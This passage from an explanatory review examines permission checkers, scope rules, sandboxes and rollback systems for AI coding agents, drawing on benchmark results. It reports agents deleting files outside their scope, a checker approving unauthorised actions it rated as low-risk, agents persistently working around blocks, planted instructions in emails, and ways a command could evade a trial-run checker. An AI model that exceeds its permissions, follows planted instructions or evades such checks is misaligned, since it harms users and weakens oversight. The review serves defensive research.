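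This is a drawback of Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs from Claude Code's checker, which protects the checker from planted instructions. A harness could partly avoid this drawback by looking up the owner itself and passing on only that field, so that the checker never reads free text from a web page or file.

### Scope statements in the products' own checkers

The three products' own checkers also improved when the researchers added the statements to the same recorded requests.

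| Product | Misses, original | Misses, with statement | False blocks, original | False blocks, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. Its drop in false blocks could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057), but the other changes are very unlikely to be chance. Claude Code's starting point of 67% is the worst of its three results on the original requests, so its improvement looks somewhat larger than it would against a typical run. Its best result was 10 misses out of 24, and a fall from 10 to 2 would still be substantial.

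The statements lowered the checkers' false-block rates as well as their miss rates, which suggests that the checkers were using the content of the statements. If the statements had only made the checkers more likely to block any action, the false-block rates would have risen.

### Running the whole job again

A checker only judges what the agent proposes, so Yang and colleagues also gave the scope statements to the agents and reran all 128 operations tasks in each of the three products. None of the 384 runs contained an action labelled as out of scope. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes.

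If the runs were independent, zero errors in 128 runs would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.3% per agent. The reruns add no evidence about how many out-of-scope actions the checkers would miss, because the agents gave them none to judge.

An agent can make better use of a scope statement than the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code, because the agent reads the tool outputs. It can search for the jobs, see who owns each one and choose only those that meet the conditions. The agents could also finish these tasks without breaking the rules, whereas in ScopeBench the stated limit blocked the only route to the goal, and agents went beyond it far more often.

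The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code's agent often tried to write to its memory file and left the task unfinished when the attempt was refused.

Avoiding wrong deletions accounts for only part of this gain. In the original runs, about 96 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended in the wrong state, but only 13 of them had out-of-scope changes. In the other 83 or so, the agent apparently failed to complete the permitted work, either because it stopped or the checker blocked it. A sentence that limits the agent to Alex's `auth` files also confirms that it may delete them, so a scope statement can help the agent finish its work as well as prevent damage.

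Stating only part of the scope seems to help much less. Wang and colleagues clarified the benchmark's terms for its environments but not the rules about owners and components, and many of their runs still hit a wrong target. They used a different system and model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing rules.

### Unauthorised but approved

Codex's checker still approved 17 to 22 of the 84 out-of-scope actions after receiving the rules. Its records show that this happened because the checker rates how well the request authorises an action, separately rates how risky the action is, and then combines the two ratings into a verdict.

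| Codex's ratings, second run with scope statements | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 6 | 0 |
| Low authorisation, medium risk | 16 | 14 |
| Low authorisation, high risk | 0 | 46 |
| Authorisation not rated, high risk | 0 | 2 |

Codex had rated authorisation as low for only 10 of these actions under the original requests. With the scope statements, it did so for 76, so it had interpreted the rules correctly in most cases. It still approved 16 of those 76, and in 15 of the 16 its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, narrowly limited or small.

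If Codex had blocked every action with a low authorisation rating, its misses in this run would have fallen from 22 to 6, or from 26% to 7%. Yang and colleagues don't report how many authorised actions also received low ratings, so the increase in false blocks is unknown.

Letting a low risk outweigh doubtful permission can be sensible when the user hasn't specified what is allowed, and OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar trade-off. But here the user had said whose files the agent could delete. The checker's view that a loss is small may not matter to a colleague whose file is deleted.

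Missing facts caused five of Qwen Code's seven remaining misses and one of Claude Code's two. All six were job cancellations where only an earlier tool output showed that the target was off limits. Three misses across Codex and Qwen Code were commands that changed nothing, such as trial runs, and arguably shouldn't count as errors. The researchers couldn't explain 10 of the 17 misses in Codex's first run because they had not saved the full reasoning.

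### Rules taken from the answer key

The main weakness of this experiment is that Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the answer key that they also used to score the checkers. Together with the original requests, the statements determine the correct label for all 389 combinations of request and target that came up, so the checkers in effect had the answers.

The results therefore show that checkers can apply complete, correct rules much better than they can guess them. They don't show how much protection a user would get by writing a rule, because the researchers didn't test incomplete or incorrect rules. Suppose Alex owns files in both `auth` and `billing` and writes only "delete my stale artifacts in dev". The files in both components meet those conditions, so a checker that follows the rule perfectly will allow the agent to delete the billing files.

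Users are also likely to leave out the conditions that matter most. Someone who doesn't know that a billing file shares the ticket number has no reason to exclude it. Many of the rules that Claude Code users write widen the agent's permissions instead of limiting them. A user who has already worked out which three files to delete may find it quicker to name them, which removes most of the ambiguity.

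Writing a statement of what is allowed would be more worthwhile if it could be reused. Eight statements, one for each combination of four task types and two environments, covered all 128 tasks. A team could put similar statements in its standing instructions, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code's checker reads. However, the benchmark's tasks are far more alike than a real team's work, and somebody would have to update the rules whenever people changed projects.

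An agent could also ask for the missing rule. Most AmPermBench prompts discourage this by telling the agent to act if it has enough information, so the original runs may understate how often agents would ask without that instruction. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the scope is uncertain, but they did not measure how many questions this would take.

### Rules written once for many users

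Some limits don't depend on the individual job, so a supplier can write them in advance. Beno (2026) tested such rules in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, including "permanently deletes data" and "reads credential material". Each rule comes with an instruction to allow the action, block it or ask the user. The checkers were mostly decision models, which return a probability for each rule rather than text.

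The test set contained 2,643 synthetic tool calls. Some were dangerous, and others, such as a trial run or a command that moves a file to the trash, only looked dangerous. Beno first gave the models a one-sentence definition of each rule, then added examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. For a rule about permanent deletion, the examples can show whether moving a file to the trash counts.

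The examples raised the share of hazards detected by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points for all 23 models in the main comparison and reduced false alarms for 21 of them. With a model called Jev 1.14, the share of missed hazards fell from 10.7% to 1.8%, and the share of harmless actions that would have interrupted the user fell from 30.6% (77 of 252) to 4.8% (12 of 252). Jev 1.14 took a median of 120 milliseconds to check an action against all the rules and cost $0.46 per thousand actions.

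Clear boundaries matter more when a checker applies many rules at once. Given only definitions, Jev 1.14 raised a false alarm on only 2.49% of the rule checks that should have been negative. But it checked each action against 23 rules that could block the action or prompt the user. If the errors were independent and evenly spread, 1 − 0.9751²³, or about 44%, of harmless actions would trigger at least one alarm. The actual rate was lower, at 30.6%, because false alarms tended to fall on the same actions.

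A model could do well just by matching the command names in the examples. To test this, Beno replaced the names with general descriptions of what the commands do. Detection by the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. Three strong models also did about as well when the same boundaries were written as ordinary prose. For them, the added information about where each rule stops seems to have mattered more than its wording or format.

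Missing evidence also limited these checkers, because a checker can't apply even a very clear rule to text it never receives. When Beno truncated actions longer than 16 kilobytes, 19 of 21 models detected 9 to 39 percentage points fewer hazards. This part of the test used only 20 actions, so the sizes of these drops are rough.

Beno's study is circular in a similar way. AI models labelled the tool calls using a detailed rulebook, and the models that wrote the examples used the same rulebook, though they had not seen the test cases. Some apparent misses under the short definitions may have been reasonable, narrower readings of those definitions. The improvement carried over to 16 new types of scenario, where 22 of 23 models detected more hazards, but the same process produced those labels too. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product based on these rules.

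A shared library of rules can define what counts as permanent deletion, but only Alex or the team can supply the local rule that Alex may delete `auth` files and not billing files. A general rule could detect the deletion, and a local rule could then determine whether the target is allowed.

### When the same action is sometimes allowed

Judgement still matters once the rules are complete. The average share of authorised actions blocked across settings fell from 25% to 9% with a scope statement, but in the common procedure GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 38% with one and 37% without. Yang and colleagues also suggest that limited model judgement may cause approval errors. They cite, among other work, *AuthGateBench* (Zhuang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests language models as authorisation gates outside any particular product.

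One way to test whether a model applies a permission is to keep the action the same and change only who authorised it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) uses this method in fifty scenarios to test guardrails, which are checkers placed in front of an agent. Each operation appears once with valid permission and once without, so a guardrail that always allows or always blocks can't do well.

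*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that receive instructions from several people. Each of its 135 pairs of scenarios repeats a request with one field changed, so that the agent should carry it out in one scenario and refuse in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that chose at random would pass 25% of the pairs. Without information about who was authorised to do what, ten leading models passed an average of 5.8%. In 55% of the pairs, they carried out the request in both scenarios.

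Siu and colleagues attribute this to missing evidence, much as Yang and colleagues do. The agent software they examined checks whether a sender may contact the agent, then passes the message on as plain text without a record of what that sender may ask for. They conclude that the harness should check authorisation itself, and that models' failures on requests they should have carried out remain an open problem.

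## Limits enforced outside the model

A language model used as a permission checker can misread a request, just as the agent can. Ordinary code avoids this problem because it compares a tool call with a rule instead of interpreting the request, and it gives the same answer every time. Some systems therefore set permissions for each task and enforce them with code. Others run a command in an environment they can restore, and keep the result only if the command's effects are acceptable.

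### Rules written for one task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the details of the call. For example:

allow `send_slack_msg` when `to` = alice

This rule lets the agent send Slack messages to the account "alice" and to nobody else. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. This default matters because lists of forbidden commands are easy to get around. In a test Rashidi describes, an automated search found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, depending on the type of bypass.

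A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes wider rules. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow posting only to "alice".

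Progent treats widening and narrowing differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P*′ take effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that can prove such statements, checks this condition. Any other change needs approval from a person or from a setting the user chose in advance. For example, if one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model might follow it and propose a rule that allows this, but the rule has no effect without approval.

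Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the software automatically approve every change that widened what the rules allowed. The initial rules, which were based on the user's request, cut the AgentDojo share to 2.5% without any later changes, so they provided most of the protection. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every change that widened them, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes to the rules needed approval.

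*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a similar system from Google called Conseca. A model writes the rules once per task, using the request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses, and gives a plain-language reason for each rule. In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules let it send email only from her account, only to work.com addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject, and forbid it to delete any email.

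The researchers tested Conseca on 20 tasks, five times each. The agent completed an average of 12.0 tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no rules and none under a fixed ban on changing anything. They also planted an email with instructions for the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in urgent emails. These results are encouraging, but they rest on one planted email and a small set of invented tasks.

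### Who writes the rule when the request is vague

In these tests, the planted instructions conflicted with the user's request, so rules based on the request excluded the attack. A vague request is harder, because the unwanted action can be a reasonable reading of it. Suppose a model turns "clean up old branches" into this rule:

allow `delete_branch` when `days_since_last_work` > 90

The rule permits all 38 deletions on the server, and the code enforces it correctly. Progent's guarantee doesn't help here, because it only prevents the rules from expanding without approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to rules that allow more than the task needs.

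To write a better rule, the model would need to know which branches belong to the programmer. A developer using Conseca could give it the branch names and their authors. But colleagues choose the names of their own branches, and a name could contain a planted instruction. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe the same trade-off with email addresses. Trusting more information allows more accurate rules but gives an attacker more ways to influence those rules.

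Even a rule that looks precise can be wrong. Conseca's published example looks for "@work.com" anywhere in the recipient's address, so it would also accept an address at `work.com.example.net`. It also requires "urgent" in the subject, so it would block a reply headed "Re: server down". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent includes tools that detect malformed or overlapping rules, but a rule that is only too broad would pass. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement systems in the survey dealt with errors made in writing the rules.

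Software can also check what an ambiguous request refers to. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes IntentFlow, which turns a request into a list of the authorised action, recipients, files and other details. It looks up phrases such as "my manager" in a manually maintained directory. If it can't resolve a phrase, it blocks the call or asks the user to confirm, depending on the version. This helps when it isn't clear which person or file the user means. It probably wouldn't help when the request leaves out a limit, as AmPermBench's prompts did with the restriction to `auth` files.

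Progent and Conseca can prompt the user to approve the rules before the agent starts. Reading one set of rules takes less effort than approving every command. As with any confirmation prompt, though, the 90-day rule should come with a list of the branches it covers.

### A planner without tools

In Wang and colleagues' Intent Contracts system, the planning model has no tools. For each step, it submits a contract with a goal of at most 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits on which files and network addresses the step may use. Code checks that the user wrote the quoted words. A smaller model then compares the goal with the user's messages and writes one tool call, covering only the part of the goal that the messages support. The planning model reads the output and proposes the next step. The smaller model is given only the amount of output and whether the call succeeded.

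This arrangement can drop unrequested work and still finish the rest. To test it, Wang and colleagues added a harmless extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message, imitating a planner that expands the job on its own. With contracts, the system finished the user's real task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 when a reviewer could only accept or refuse the planner's whole command. Neither arrangement ever carried out the extra request.

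Contracts did not reduce out-of-scope actions on vague requests. On AmPermBench prompts that clearly named the environment, the system with contracts changed something out of scope in 29 of 96 runs, compared with 14 of 96 when the planner used its own tools. Much of the difference arose because the system with contracts made changes in more runs (64 instead of 35), while a similar share of those runs went out of scope. All 29 errors came from requests that referred to a range of tickets, and none came from the 48 requests that gave an exact name or referred to the user's own object for a single ticket.

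The smaller model couldn't catch these errors because it never saw the environment. In the branch clean-up, a contract could list all 38 branches and correctly quote "clean up old branches" without showing whose branches they were. When Wang and colleagues told the smaller model to decline if it was unsure, the system still went out of scope in 30 of 96 runs.

In these runs, the contracts listed every object that the system changed, so someone who compared them with the request could find each out-of-scope change. This helps most when the change can still be undone. But the method is slow, taking a median of three and a half minutes per run compared with 25 seconds for the planner alone.

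### Agents in restricted environments

An effective limit will also stop some legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 programming tasks. In the strictest setting, Linux blocked all internet addresses outside a fixed list, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents received no warning and discovered each restriction when a command failed.

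Under the restrictions, all 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more per task. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost rose by only 21.4%. Seven of the tasks could not be solved within the restrictions. When those tasks are excluded, the drops in success rate range from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

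Agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. The table covers the 82 tasks that could still be solved.

| Result | No restrictions | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The researchers also ran two tasks 100 times each under the strictest setting. The median cost roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the usual route was blocked. These workarounds were legitimate, but the PocketOS agent was similarly persistent when its credential failed and it looked for another. A limit therefore has to cover every route to the same effect, because an agent barred from one command may just use a different one.

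Progent and Conseca give the agent a reason when they block a call, which might prevent some of this wasted effort. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much restrictions hurt the agent's performance, but didn't test explanations or measure how much harm the restrictions prevented. They found that they could predict the drop in success by checking whether a task's published solution still worked under the restrictions. Success barely changed when it did (73.8% to 71.8%), but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% when the task needed a different solution. A team can therefore run a known solution under its planned restrictions to predict their effect before deploying an agent.

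### A trial run before the decision

Rules about tool calls can't always prevent harm, because the text of a command may not show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which clears away the results of earlier builds and then rebuilds the program. Each project defines `clean` in a file called the Makefile. The user's request and the agent's command are the same in two projects, but in one `clean` deletes only `build/`, which the next build recreates, while in the other it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history.

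The researchers' system, Caper, runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. **Snapshot.** Caper saves the state of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. **Traced run.** It runs the command there with the network switched off. It records which files the command reads and changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts, and it holds back the output from the agent.
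3. **Report.** It reduces this record to a short list of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report shows the changed lines. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.
4. **Decision.** A language model separate from the agent compares these effects with the user's task and answers "allow" or "block", with a reason.
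5. **Keep or restore.** After "allow", Caper keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. After "block", it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled program. The report showed that the program had also replaced the source file `src/app.js` with a comment. Caper restored the file, and the agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself. Decisions took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the snapshot and tracing added about half a second to each allowed command.

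### Results on visible and hidden harm

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks in realistic project folders. Some folders contain planted instructions. In other tasks, there is a dangerous shortcut to completing a reasonable request, or project files warn that carrying out the request directly would do damage. Hu and colleagues tested 13 older models and found harm in 70.1% of runs with planted instructions, 68.3% with dangerous shortcuts and 82.5% with warnings. These rates leave out runs in which the agent failed to do the task or refused it needlessly, so they aren't comparable with Caper's.

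Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from an earlier set of tasks with hidden harm. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites another file. Each task also has a harmless version with the same request, command and other files, but without the damaging code in the tool. The table compares Caper with two of the six existing systems tested and with running the agent unchecked.

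| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, before the user's review | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Across the six existing systems, harm ranged from 14.8% to 21.2% on SABER and from 35.3% to 94.1% on the hidden-harm tasks. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same model to make decisions.

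The researchers also varied what the deciding model received. Given only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects by reading the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, but 61.8% of the twins were still blocked. Given the observed effects, Caper blocked only one of the 102 twins.

A report of effects can still miss a harmful change. In one case, a database migration also deleted three tables, and Caper blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The script had compacted the file after deleting the tables. If it hadn't, the file would probably have stayed the same size, and the report might have looked like one for an ordinary migration.

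Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring after finding false alarms in their own runs. Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with 16.0–23.4% for the existing systems. The main comparison excludes tasks on which any system lacked a final verdict. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 580 tasks, with harm in 39 under Caper and 86 under auto mode.

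Caper's advantage disappears on tasks involving data destruction. Harm occurred in 14.3% of those tasks with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, which is probably a difference of one task. Caper also blocked 23.7% of all commands on SABER, and the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks, compared with 57.4% with no approval step. SABER has no matching harmless tasks, so it isn't clear how many of those blocks were mistakes.

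Each system ran each task only once, so chance could easily explain the small differences between Caper's two versions on the hidden-harm tasks, though it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 39 against 86. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who tries to defeat Caper, for example with a program that waits until after the trial to do its damage. Caper checks only shell commands, so a harmful edit made with the harness's own file tools would bypass it.

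### When the effects are known but the request is vague

On the hidden-harm tasks, the deciding model did best when it saw only the command and its effects, without the user's request. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the model blocked none of the twins. These tasks evidently don't depend much on what the user meant, since an action like replacing a source file with a comment is wrong under almost any request.

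Suppose the agent in the branch clean-up deletes all 14 local branches on the programmer's laptop, though only five were finished. Caper's report could list the 14 deletions accurately, but the model would still have to decide whether "old branches" covered the other nine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this decision depends on a model's judgement, which can vary between runs. When they tried a weaker model, the report of effects cut its share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

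### Staged changes for a person to review

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that puts an agent's changes in a staging area. The real files stay unchanged until the user commits the changes, and the agent can't commit them itself. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent what changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harm. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task. In one of these, it noted that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but treated this as normal. The deletion was only staged, so the real folder was safe.

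On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. But a script gave those responses, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would spot harmful changes in the final review. A list of deleted files gives users more information than a command does, but those who approve prompts by reflex may also commit changes by reflex.

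The 35.3% harm rate for YoloFS in the Caper experiment measures harm in the staged files before any user reviewed them, so a careful user could still have rejected the damage. The agent reversed at least one change in 66 of the 102 runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it reversed nothing.

A similar system on Windows could have saved the project with the junctions. The script would have finished, and the developer would have seen thousands of deletions in the live project before they affected the real files.

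### What rollback cannot undo

Caper and YoloFS restore files on the machine where the agent works. They can't undo a sent email, a payment, a deletion on somebody else's server or a password leak. YoloFS therefore asks the user before an agent reads a protected file. Caper lets a command read such a file during the trial because the network is off and the agent hasn't yet received the output. It then includes the read in its report.

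Switching off the network makes the trial safe but hides what a remote command would do. If the agent tried to delete the 38 branches on the server, the report would show an attempted connection but no deleted branches. If the model allowed the command, the harness would have to rerun it with the network on, and a local snapshot could not undo the deletion.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The report would then include the request itself, though in the PocketOS case the request would still not have revealed what the volume held. A script that first requests a list of branches from the server might also receive an empty placeholder and never attempt the deletions it would make in real use.

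These actions therefore still need confirmation before they happen, with a prompt that shows the real target. Task-specific rules can reduce the number of prompts, because they apply whether or not an action is reversible. A user booking a trip might allow payments of up to €200 to one named hotel and require confirmation for any other payment. Some services can also make their own actions reversible, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. Where no such delay is possible, Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to keep asking the user, and give the example of an agent that can unlock a door.
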